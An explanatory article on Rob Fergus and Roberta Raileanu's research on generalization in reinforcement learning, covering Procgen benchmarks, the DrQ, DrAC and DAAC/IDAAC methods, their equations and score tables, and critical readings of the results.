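# Rob Fergus's research on generalization in reinforcement learning and its bearing on robustness

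## The problem: agents that fail on levels they have not seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers long tested agents in the same environments they had trained in, so a high score could come from real skill or from a memorized routine. Work on generalization tries to distinguish the two by testing agents in environments that differ from those used in training. In 2020 and 2021, the computer scientist Rob Fergus, his doctoral student Roberta Raileanu and colleagues at New York University (NYU) studied a fairly narrow version of the problem: why an agent that plays some levels of a video game well fails on other levels of the same game, and what changes to training would help. Their results bear on robustness, an AI system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those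 in training.

Fergus is a professor of computer science at NYU, according to its *Tenure-Track Faculty* page. In 2013 he helped Yann LeCun found Facebook AI Research (FAIR), now Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, and he later spent five years as a research director at Google DeepMind. He returned to Meta in May 2025 to replace Joelle Pineau as head of FAIR (Digital Watch, *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab*). That August, Meta made FAIR one of four parts of its Superintelligence Labs. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* described Fergus as running the lab operationally while LeCun, who has since left Meta, headed its long-term research. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* still called Fergus head of FAIR in June 2026, and AI Engineer's *FAIR, Meta*, a conference directory page with sources checked that August, lists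 him as leading the lab's longer-term research. The security researcher Dawn Song joined Meta in June 2026 as vice-president of AI research, a separate position, according to Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*. Axios reported that she answers to another executive, Nat Friedman, while Sanmi Koyejo, a co-founder of her former company, answers to Fergus.

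### How an agent learns

At each step, an agent receives an observation, here an image of a game, and chooses an action. The environment then returns the next observation and a numerical reward, which may be zero for long stretches. In CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the only reward is a fixed positive amount for reaching a single coin at the end of the level.

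The agent's task is to maximize total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. Cobbe and colleagues chose 0.999 for CoinRun because an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. At 0.999, a coin 500 steps away counts for about 61% of its reward. At 0.99, it would count for less than 1%, and the agent would have little to learn from on long levels.

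Three terms recur below. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent observes. The value function estimates the return, which is the total discounted reward the agent will collect from a given state onward. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the average return of the current policy from the same state. Suppose the value of standing in front of a pit is 0.6. If jumping has an expected return of 0.7, its advantage is +0.1. If walking on means certain death and a return of zero, its advantage is −0.6.

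Actor-critic algorithms train a policy (the actor) using a value function (the critic). The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to calculate advantages, then makes actions with positive advantages more probable and the others less so. In many implementations the actor and the critic share most of one network, which is efficient, but Raileanu and Fergus later gave up this sharing.

The standard algorithm of this family is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. PPO lets the current policy play for a while, records what happened and uses the record for several rounds of updates. After the first round, though, the policy is no longer the one that produced the record, and the further it drifts, the less the recorded advantages say about it. PPO therefore tracks a probability ratio $r_t(\theta)$, which is the probability that the updated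 policy gives to the recorded action at step $t$, divided by the probability that the old policy gave to it. The algorithm maximizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \bar{r}_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network and $\hat{A}_t$ for the estimated advantage. The clipped ratio $\bar{r}_t(\theta)$ equals $r_t(\theta)$ as long as that lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise stops at the nearer of these two limits. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 10%, the objective rewards raising it to 12% and offers nothing for going further on the same data. For a bad action the incentive stops at 8%. Taking the minimum of the two terms means that the cut-off limits only the gains: when an update has made a bad action much more likely, the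 full penalty stays in place. The complete training loss also includes the critic's prediction error and, usually, a small bonus for randomness in the policy.

### The formal problem

PPO improves the policy on the levels the agent plays, and its objective doesn't include any others. The NYU papers represent those other levels explicitly by treating every level as a separate partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical description of a decision problem. A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function, a discount factor and a rule for what the agent observes in each state. "Partially observable" means that the observation can leave out part of the state, such as the end of a level that is off the screen.

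A distribution $q$ over such problems stands for the whole game. The agent trains on a fixed sample of levels $m_1, \dots, m_n$ from $q$, but its goal is a policy $\pi$ with a high expected reward over the entire distribution:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q,\ \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_m(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R_m(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward in level $m$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The test is "zero-shot", meaning the agent gets no further training on the new levels.

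With a small sample, a policy can do very well on the $n$ training levels but badly on $J$. This can happen when the policy relies on a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts reward or value in training but has no causal connection with it. If only one training level has a blue background, a network can learn to recognize that level by its colour and repeat the moves that worked there. This raises the training score, just as learning to jump over obstacles does. The generalization gap is the difference between the scores on training levels and unseen levels, and an agent with a large gap has overfitted.

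### How many levels it takes

Cobbe and colleagues measured the gap in CoinRun, a game that can generate a practically unlimited number of levels. They trained nine agents with PPO, each for 256 million steps. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, while the ninth played a new level in every episode, about two million in all. They averaged each agent's performance over 10,000 episodes and ran the whole experiment five times. Overfitting was substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. These are large numbers for a simple game in which the character only has to run from left to right past some obstacles.

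In the same paper, Cobbe and colleagues tried several remedies on agents trained on 500 levels. A deeper network generalized better, as did agents trained with standard tools of supervised learning. These included a penalty on large weights and data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the observations (here, with parts of the image covered by randomly coloured rectangles). Combining several of these tools gave only slightly better results than using one, and the researchers suspected that the tools all acted on similar underlying causes. Injecting randomness into the agent's actions helped more than any of them. These results did not show what exactly the agents were overfitting to, and the evidence on remedies came from a single game.

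To get past that limit, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, released Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. A program generates each level's layout and graphics, and determines when and where objects appear. The researchers varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels and trained every agent for 200 million steps. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all the games, and closing the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, enlarging the training set past a certain point also raised scores on the training levels themselves, contrary to experience in supervised learning. The researchers attributed this to an implicit curriculum, in which skills learned on easy levels carry over to hard ones.

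Cobbe and colleagues also had agents play a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from the first, which is roughly how training works on the older Atari benchmarks. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The NYU work starts from these findings. A designer who can generate 10,000 levels may not need a better algorithm, but such variety is rare outside games, so the practical question is what an agent can learn from a few hundred levels.

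### The Procgen protocol and its scores

In every Procgen game, the agent sees a 64×64-pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. The games need little memory, and the designers believe more than 99% of the levels are solvable. Procgen has two difficulty settings. In the hard setting, agents train on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours per game on a graphics processor. In the easy setting, which the NYU papers use, they train on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about three hours. In both settings, the test levels come from the full distribution.

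The easy setting deliberately provides only 200 training levels, which is far too few for plain PPO. In her doctoral thesis, *Towards More General and Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Raileanu (2021) compared PPO agents trained on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels. In most games the test score rose with the number of levels. The scarcity of training data in the easy setting leaves room for a better method to show an effect.

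Raw scores differ from game to game, so a summary over all 16 needs a common scale. The NYU papers use PPO-normalized scores, which express a method's score as a percentage of PPO's score on the same game and are then averaged over games. For example, if PPO scores 5 points in one game and 20 in another, and a new method scores 6 and 18, the new method's normalized scores are 120% and 90%, for an average of 105%. Its raw average would be lower than PPO's, at 12 points against 12.5, because points are easier to earn in the second game.

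The scale compares an agent's score with PPO's, not with perfect play. If PPO scores 1 point in a game with a maximum of 10, an agent that scores 2 gets 200%, although it still fails most of the time. Cobbe and colleagues use a different "normalized return", which places each score between a fixed minimum and maximum for the game, so their figures are not comparable with the NYU group's. In some Procgen games, the generalization gap is small only because the agent plays badly on both training and test levels, so the gap has to be read alongside the test score.

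### Two meanings of robustness

In CoinRun and Procgen, the same generator produces the training and test levels, so the test measures how well an agent handles new levels of a familiar kind. This is already difficult, as the numbers above show, but robustness also includes the harder problem of handling out-of-distribution settings, which differ in kind from anything in training. Raileanu motivates her thesis with autonomous vehicles and home robots, which will encounter both familiar and out-of-distribution kinds of new settings.

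Some researchers had already tested the harder demand. Cobbe and colleagues describe a 2018 benchmark in which Charles Packer and colleagues changed the internal parameters of six classic environments and tested agents inside and outside the range they had trained on. The same year, Niels Justesen and colleagues found that agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which level generators were used in training. The border between the two demands therefore depends partly on how the generator is designed, since a more varied generator makes some unfamiliar settings familiar.

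However, test levels cannot show how an agent handles changes that their generator never makes. In CoinRun, the character always starts on the far left and the coin is always on the far right. An agent that looks for coins and an agent that runs to the right can therefore earn the same score on every level, seen or unseen. This makes goal misgeneralization possible, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

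### The order of the joint papers

Raileanu completed her thesis under Fergus in September 2021 and arranged it by problem rather than by date. It begins with generalization to new levels, covering a data augmentation method (DrAC, 2020) and then the separation of policy and value (DAAC and IDAAC, 2021). Later chapters cover exploration, adaptation to new dynamics, and interaction with other agents. The chapter on other agents is based on the oldest of the joint papers, from 2018. The thesis does not include DrQ, a related augmentation method for a different family of algorithms, which Fergus published with Ilya Kostrikov and Denis Yarats in spring 2020.

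The 2020 paper on adaptation deals with changed dynamics, where the same action has different physical effects in different environments. The method learns a compact numerical description of each environment and each policy, and a value function that predicts how well a given policy will do in a given environment. In a new environment, the agent acts for a few steps, estimates which kind of environment it is in and switches to the policy predicted to do best, all within a single episode. The agent therefore gets a little experience of the new environment before it has to perform well, whereas on Procgen it must play an unseen level with the policy it learned in training.

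## Data augmentation with consistency losses

Cobbe and colleagues had already found that training on altered images helps somewhat in CoinRun. The NYU group first used the technique for a different purpose, to reduce the large amount of experience that agents need when they learn from images. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) did this by shifting the images a few pixels. Most of the ideas behind the group's later work on generalization came from this method, DrQ (data-regularized Q).

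### Shifted images and the value estimate

DrQ builds mainly on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which, unlike PPO, stores a large amount of past experience and reuses it many times. SAC's critic is a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Kostrikov and colleagues first trained SAC using image-processing networks with between 220,000 and 2.4 million weights. Larger networks tended to do worse, a sign that they were overfitting to the limited experience.

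As a remedy, each time the algorithm draws an 84×84-pixel image from the store, it pads every side with four pixels that repeat the border, then cuts out a random 84×84 window. This shifts the picture by up to four pixels. With these shifts, large and small networks performed about equally well.

A shift of a few pixels should not change what an action is worth, and DrQ uses this fact a second time. SAC trains the Q-function toward a target, made up of the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. DrQ averages that value over $K$ shifted copies of the next image:

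$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\left(f(s',\nu_k),\,a'_k\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $f$ is the shift, $\nu_k$ is its random size and direction, and $a'_k$ is the action the policy picks for the $k$-th shifted copy. DrQ then trains the Q-function to predict the same $y$ from $M$ shifted copies of the current image. The averaging makes the target less noisy, and the shared target encourages similar estimates across the copies. In the main experiments, $K$ and $M$ were both 2.

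The gains were largest when data was scarce. On Walker Walk, a simulated-body task from the DeepMind Control Suite, DrQ scored 612 after 100,000 steps, against 428 for the best competing image-based method. After 500,000 steps, the lead had shrunk to 921 against 906. On Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 training steps on each of 26 games, adding augmentation to a Q-learning agent raised its median score from 0.058 to 0.268, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human's score. That version used $K = M = 1$, so the gain came from altering the images, without any averaging.

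In all these experiments, the agents trained and played in the same environment. Kostrikov and colleagues aimed to learn a single task from less data, which they distinguished from generalizing to new game levels.

### Which alterations are safe

Kostrikov and colleagues call a transformation optimality-invariant if $Q(s,a) = Q(f(s,\nu),a)$ for every state, every action and every setting $\nu$ of the transformation. PPO learns a policy and a value function instead of a Q-function, so Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, restated the condition for those two:

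$$V(s) = V(f(s,\nu)) \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(a\,|\,s) = \pi(a\,|\,f(s,\nu))$$

Whether an image can be altered safely depends on the task. Mirroring a picture of a cat doesn't change its label in image recognition, but mirroring a game image can make the recorded action wrong. Suppose a coin lies to the right of the character and the agent earns a reward for moving right. The mirrored image shows the coin on the left, but the recorded action is still "right", so the agent learns to walk away from coins. Removing colour does similar damage in any game where only colour distinguishes a danger from a prize. Someone who doesn't know the game can't tell from the images alone which alterations are safe.

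### Why altered images upset PPO

The obvious way to use augmentation is to alter the stored observations and change nothing else. RAD (reinforcement learning with augmented data), which another group released at about the same time as DrQ, does this. For PPO, however, it corrupts the probability ratio, which becomes

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\,|\,f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\,|\,s)}$$

The agent chose its action based on the original image, but the updated policy receives the altered one. Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.5 on the original image, and the same network, before any update, gives it 0.9 on the altered image. The ratio of the new probability to the old is then 1.8, although it should be 1 because the policy has not changed.

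Because PPO clips the ratio, the effect of this error depends on whether the action was good or bad. At a ratio of 1.8, PPO learns nothing from a good action, since the ratio is already past the cut-off of 1.2, but it penalizes a bad action with 1.8 times the proper weight. The error can be any size, because an alteration can change the network's output by any amount.

Using the altered image in both the numerator and denominator brings the initial ratio back to 1, but Raileanu and colleagues reject this too. The agent sampled its actions using the original image, so the probabilities computed from the altered image are wrong for how often each action should appear in the record. SAC does not reweight recorded actions in this way, which is why DrQ could alter its images freely.

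The problem also showed up in practice. Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on three Procgen games with two fairly drastic alterations, grayscale and random convolution (a random filter that changes colours and textures). Agents trained this way with RAD could do far worse than agents trained with plain PPO.

### DrAC and the choice of augmentation

Their own method, DrAC (data-regularized actor-critic), computes the PPO objective on the original images only. The altered images enter through two extra losses. For each recorded observation, DrAC makes an altered copy and compares the network's outputs for the two:

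$$G_\pi = \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(a\,|\,s)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(a\,|\,f(s,\nu))\right], \qquad G_V = \left(V(s) - V(f(s,\nu))\right)^2$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are equal. The agent then maximizes

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

where $J_{\text{PPO}}$ is the full PPO objective and $\alpha_r$ sets the weight of the losses. Raileanu and colleagues tried six values and settled on 0.1.

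Suppose the game in the example above has only two actions, so the policy is 50–50 on the original image and 90–10 on the altered one. The policy loss is then about 0.51. If the value estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, the value loss is 0.04, and the total penalty is 0.1 × (0.51 + 0.04), or 0.055. DrAC treats the outputs for the original image as fixed targets, so training moves the outputs for the altered image toward them.

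The losses reward agreement whatever the alteration is. With a harmful flip, they would teach the agent to respond in the same way to two situations that call for opposite moves, so someone or something has to choose the augmentation. UCB-DrAC automates this choice among eight candidates: crop (in effect a random shift), grayscale, flip, rotation, random convolution, colour jitter, and two kinds of cutout, which cover part of the image. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler facing eight slot machines with unknown payouts. Before update $t$, it picks

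$$f_t = \arg\max_{f}\left[\,Q_t(f) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(f)}}\,\right]$$

Here $Q_t(f)$ is the agent's average return after its last ten updates with augmentation $f$, not the critic's Q-function. $N_t(f)$ is the number of times the rule has picked $f$, and $c$ was 0.1. The first term is larger for augmentations that have worked well recently, and the second is larger for those the rule has seldom tried. After 1,000 updates, the second term adds 0.083 for an augmentation used 10 times and 0.012 for one used 500 times. The short window matters because returns rise as the agent improves, so including old returns would make an augmentation look worse than it is.

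In Dodgeball, the rule settled on crop early. In Ninja, where the candidates had similar effects at first, it took 15 million of the 25 million training steps to settle on colour jitter.

Raileanu and colleagues also tried two learned alternatives. In RL2-DrAC, a recurrent network learns to pick from the same eight augmentations. In Meta-DrAC, a small convolutional network learns to alter the images directly. The two methods had mean test scores of only 105.3 and 101.2, against 100 for PPO.

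### Scores on Procgen

The researchers trained each method with 10 random seeds per game and averaged 100 episodes per seed. These are the mean PPO-normalized scores over all 16 games:

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels | Standard deviation (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 8.5 |
| RAD, best augmentation per game | 109.1 | 131.3 | 9.4 |
| DrAC, best augmentation per game | 119.6 | 138.1 | 10.5 |
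| UCB-RAD (bandit, no consistency losses) | 104.8 | 125.9 | 9.5 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 | 8.4 |
| DrAC, crop in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 | 11.0 |
| DrAC, random choice at each update | 99.5 | 103.4 | 7.0 |
| DrAC, policy loss only | 117.7 | 126.6 | 9.0 |
| DrAC, value loss only | 108.2 | 115.4 | 8.5 |

UCB-DrAC's mean gain of 40% over PPO is much larger than the noise, but the gain varied widely by game. Its median score was 118.5, and games such as BigFish, where the raw score rose from 4.0 to 9.7, raised the mean above that. On CoinRun, UCB-DrAC and PPO tied at 8.5. Large generalization gaps also remained. In Heist, for example, UCB-DrAC scored 6.9 on training levels and 4.0 on unseen ones.

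The case for the consistency losses themselves is weaker than the theory suggests. With the best augmentation in each game, DrAC beat RAD by 6.8 points. If the standard deviations describe the spread over ten seeds, this gap is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. Most of it also seems to come from one game, Dodgeball. Raileanu and colleagues list PPO's Dodgeball score on unseen levels as 11.7, which appears to be a misprint, because PPO scored only 4.2 on the training levels and the published averages come out roughly right only with a figure near 1.7. Using 1.7, Dodgeball accounts for about 5.5 points of the gap, and DrAC leads by less than 2 points over the other 15 games.

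The researchers picked the "best" augmentation by performance on the test environments, which raises the scores of both DrAC and RAD. Even so, on BossFight, DrAC with the chosen augmentation, flip, scored slightly below PPO, at 7.5 against 7.7. UCB-DrAC chooses during training, using returns on the training levels, so matching DrAC is more impressive than the scores alone suggest. The losses also mattered more with this method of selection, as UCB-DrAC beat UCB-RAD by 13.8 points. This is probably because the bandit has to try unsuitable augmentations, which damage PPO when nothing protects its objective.

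Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* that UCB-DrAC depends on a grid search over its new settings while all others stay fixed. They took the published DrAC code and trained four agents at a time on seven Procgen games, adjusting the augmentation together with settings such as the learning rate. Their best variant scored higher than the published UCB-DrAC results in five of the seven games, for example 36.3 against 30.2 in StarPilot. They warned that choosing agents by training performance ignores generalization and may discard those that would do best on new levels. The same objection applies to UCB-DrAC's bandit, which also chooses by training performance.

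Augmentation also combines well with other methods for improving generalization. Prioritized Level Replay, which picks training levels by how much the agent can still learn from them, scored 128.3 on its own and about 176 with UCB-DrAC. Raileanu reports that the same combination improved on PPO by 87% on Procgen's hard setting. In 2021, she and Fergus outperformed their own UCB-DrAC with IDAAC, which uses separate networks for the policy and value function.

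### When only the background changes

Raileanu and colleagues directly tested what the agent had learned to ignore, which a better score on new levels doesn't show. They took observations from training levels and replaced the background with one from a different Procgen game. This changed nothing that affects play, so an ideal agent would act exactly as before.

Their first measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's action probabilities before and after the swap. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, and it is zero when they are identical. The mean was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. UCB-DrAC's divergence was about a third lower than PPO's, and RAD, which trains on altered images without the consistency losses, achieved most of that reduction. UCB-DrAC's average response to irrelevant scenery was still larger than a change from 50–50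 to 90–10 between two actions, which has a divergence of 0.10 with natural logarithms and 0.15 with base-2 logarithms.

The second measure, cycle-consistency, concerns the network's internal representation. It compares two runs through the same layout with different backgrounds. It matches frame $i$ of the first run to the frame of the second run with the most similar activations in the network's next-to-last layer, then matches that frame back to the closest one in the first run. Frame $i$ is cycle-consistent if this second match is frame $i$ or a direct neighbour. The share of cycle-consistent frames was 20.5% for PPO, 24.4% for RAD and 27.7% for UCB-DrAC. In a stricter three-way version with a third run, the shares were 12.7%, 15.9% and 17.3%. Some frames may fail only because a run contains many similar moments, so even a fully invariant agent might not reach 100%.

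The researchers also placed moving videos behind four DeepMind Control tasks, drawing a new video for each episode. Some videos were synthetic and others showed natural scenes. Over five seeds, UCB-DrAC outperformed PPO and RAD on all four tasks with both kinds, but the absolute scores were modest. On Cheetah Run with natural videos, the plots in Raileanu's thesis stay below 140, while DrQ had reached 660 on the same task with a plain background. The two methods use different base algorithms, so the videos can't account for the whole difference.

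### Augmentation since DrAC

Researchers still build on these methods, but few rely on augmentation alone. *Now You See That* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to walk from raw pixels, names DrAC as an example of consistency regularization and calls such additional objectives essential. *VIGOR* (2026) describes an alternative in which frozen image networks, pretrained on large datasets, supply features that can generalize without augmentation. *DeGuV* (2025) notes that augmentation slows learning by enlarging the range of images an agent must handle. Stronger alterations probably affect learning differently from the four-pixel shifts that produced DrQ's gains on the control tasks, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the two papers.

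Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*. They used PPO to train two vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robots acted on clean images, and the researchers altered images only during updates. They then tested the models on simulated tasks with unfamiliar textures, lighting, layouts, camera positions and sensor noise.

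Training collapsed whenever the actor received altered images. For the model $\pi_{0.5}$, success on the unfamiliar tasks was 73.9% without augmentation and 0.1% when both actor and critic received altered images. PPO clipped a growing share of the updates, as expected from the faulty ratio that Raileanu and colleagues had described. Altering only the critic's images, by blending in unrelated photographs, raised success to 81.7%. The same change did not help the second model, GR00T N1.5, but random shifts raised its success from 66% to 76%. Grooten and Vanschoren trained only once per configuration, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the collapse occurred in both models.

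Each augmentation helped most against the changes it resembled, with blended photographs helping most against sensor noise and shifts against new camera positions. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) recommends combining augmentations to avoid the bias of a single one, but in both robot models, combining the two did worse than using the better one alone.

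Grooten and Vanschoren conclude that augmentation belongs only in the critic, which conflicts with earlier evidence. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SADA, a 2024 method that became more stable by altering the inputs of both actor and critic. On Procgen, DrAC's policy loss alone (126.6) outperformed its value loss alone (115.4). The robot experiments did not include DrAC's losses, which constrain the actor without changing the PPO ratio. They also kept the image-processing part of each model frozen, so the critic could influence the actor only through better advantage estimates. In the Procgen agents, the actor and critic shared one network, so whatever the critic learned about an image also changed the features available to the policy.

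## Separate networks for policy and value

In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued that sharing one network between actor and critic is a cause of overfitting. Predicting the value of a scene often requires information that identifies the level, which usually isn't needed to choose a good action. They call this mismatch the policy-value representation asymmetry.

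### Two levels that begin alike

Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the goal is always to the right and reaching it earns 10 points. Two training levels open with equivalent scenes, except that one has a black background and the other a blue one. The best action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening scenes have different values:

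$$V_{\text{black}} = 10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76, \qquad V_{\text{blue}} = 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

The end of the level is off the screen, so nothing visible that matters for play reveals the level's length. A critic that cannot tell the two scenes apart does best by predicting about 9.64 for both, which is off by about 0.125 each time. It can remove this error by learning a spurious correlation between black backgrounds and higher values. If the policy uses the same features, it may come to depend on the background too.

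A difference of 0.25 points is small, so length alone may not push a network very hard toward memorizing levels. But the return that the critic estimates also depends on how often the agent dies under the current policy. If the agent finishes one level nine times in ten and another only half the time, their values are roughly 9 and 5. Differences in difficulty therefore probably push the critic to recognize levels more strongly than differences in length do.

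Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this kind of memorization in a PPO agent trained on 200 levels of Ninja. Its value estimates rose almost linearly over the course of a level, as the true value does, even though a single image doesn't show how many steps remain. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels had no such trend.

### Why splitting the network is not enough

The obvious remedy is to give the policy and the value function separate networks. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues had tried this with PPO on Procgen in *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020). Training performance fell drastically, and in many games the agents made no visible progress. Raileanu and Fergus attribute this to the policy's sparse, noisy training signal. Without the denser signal from the value loss, the policy network struggles to learn useful features from images.

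Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) avoids this problem by alternating between two phases. In the policy phase, it runs 32 rounds of PPO with separate networks. In the auxiliary phase, it makes six passes over all the data from those rounds, training an extra output of the policy network to predict value. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the action probabilities close to what they were. Cobbe and colleagues designed PPG to learn from less experience, and they tested it only on the distribution of levels it was trained on. PPG still feeds value information into the policy network, which Raileanu and Fergus wanted to avoid.

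Their method, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), trains the policy network to predict the advantage instead. Suppose a Ninja agent wastes its first step and then plays perfectly. Its return is multiplied by 0.999, so the advantage of the wasted step is −0.0098 in the black level and −0.0095 in the blue one. The values of the two scenes differ by 0.25, but the advantages differ by only about 0.00025. Recognizing the level therefore barely improves the network's advantage predictions.

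The policy network, with weights $\theta$, maximizes

$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_\pi + 0.01\,S_\pi - 0.25\,L_A$$

Here $J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective, $S_\pi$ is the bonus for randomness, and the two numbers are the weights for Procgen. The last term penalizes errors in predicting the advantage: $L_A$ is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and a target $\hat{A}_t$. This target comes from the separate value network $V_\phi$:

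$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge t} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V_\phi(s_{k+1}) - V_\phi(s_k)$$

Each $\delta_k$ measures how much better step $k$ turned out than the critic had predicted, and $\lambda = 0.95$ gives later steps less weight. The value network trains on the squared difference between its estimate and the discounted reward that followed. Because the networks are separate, the value network can memorize levels without passing level-specific features on to the policy. The two networks can also train for different amounts on the same data. The value network makes nine passes over each batch and the policy network makes one, whereas PPO makes three for both.

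### Hiding the order of observations

IDAAC (invariant DAAC) adds a loss that discourages the policy network from encoding how far an episode has progressed, and thus how many steps remain. A small extra network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two observations from the same episode. It outputs a probability $D$ that the first observation came earlier, and it trains to get the order right. The part of the policy network that processes images trains against it, by minimizing

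$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D)$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the discriminator can only guess ($D = 0.5$), and rises to 1.20 at $D = 0.9$. IDAAC subtracts $L_E$ from the DAAC objective with a weight of 0.001.

Raileanu and Fergus expect this to help most where the agent sees only part of a level, has to reach a goal, and plays episodes of varying length. The same loss would hurt the policy in a task where the right action depends on the time already spent.

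### Results on Procgen

The researchers trained each method with 10 random seeds per game in the easy setting. These are the mean PPO-normalized scores, with standard deviations:

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 ± 8.0 | 139.7 ± 8.3 |
| PPG | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
| DAAC | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 163.7 ± 6.1 |

PPG clearly leads on training levels, although Raileanu and Fergus write that their two methods outperform all the baselines on both training and unseen levels. On unseen levels, IDAAC scores 1.4 points higher than DAAC, a difference of about half a standard error, so these averages are no evidence that the adversarial loss helps.

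IDAAC's lead of 11.5 points over PPG is well outside the variation between seeds, but it comes mostly from two games. In BigFish, IDAAC scored 18.5 against PPG's 11.2, and in Plunder 23.3 against 14.3. PPG scored higher in StarPilot, 47.2 to 37.0. Without BigFish and Plunder, IDAAC leads by only about 3 points across the remaining 14 games. This figure is approximate because averages recomputed from the per-game scores don't exactly match the published ones.

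*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) re-analysed the runs behind these scores and also found that the PPO-normalized means depended heavily on a few games. For many of the claimed improvements, the newer method had a 50–70% chance of beating the older one on a randomly chosen game.

IDAAC didn't always shrink the generalization gap. In Ninja, the game used in the motivating example, it raised the score on unseen levels from PPO's 5.9 to 6.8, but it raised the training score from 7.3 to 8.9, so the gap grew from 1.4 to 2.1. In Maze the gap fell from 3.6 to 0.8, almost entirely because the training score dropped from 9.1 to 6.4. IDAAC's better scores on unseen levels therefore can't all come from less overfitting, since in some games the agent also learned more during training.

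### Does an accurate critic cause overfitting?

To test their explanation, Raileanu and Fergus compared the value errors of PPO agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels of each game. In most games, the agents with higher test scores also had larger value errors. This is the opposite of what researchers expect in a single environment, where more accurate value predictions usually help the agent learn. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that in a shared network, accurate value predictions are a sign that the features overfit.

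The correlation is weak evidence for this causal claim, because the number of levels could produce both trends separately. More levels are harder to memorize, which raises the value error, and they give the policy more varied practice, which raises the test score. Agents with entirely separate networks could show the same pattern. A stronger test would keep the training levels fixed and change only how value information reaches the policy.

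Two ablations, run with five seeds, come closer to this. DVAC keeps the separate value network but has the policy network predict value instead of advantage. AAC keeps PPO's single network and adds an advantage prediction. DAAC outperformed both in most games and was comparable in CaveFlyer and Maze. Since DVAC also has a separate value network, DAAC's better results suggest that the policy network's prediction target matters too. DAAC's improvement over AAC fits the claim that value training harms the policy's features, but it may also come from DAAC's separate training schedules, which aren't possible with AAC's single network.

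Raileanu and Fergus also swapped the backgrounds of 1,000 observations in Ninja, Jumper and Climber. The features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and PPG, but the changes in action probabilities did not differ significantly between methods. They call the second result inconclusive because some Procgen actions have identical effects, so two policies can assign different probabilities and still play the same way. The same caveat applies to the Jensen–Shannon divergences reported earlier for UCB-DrAC.

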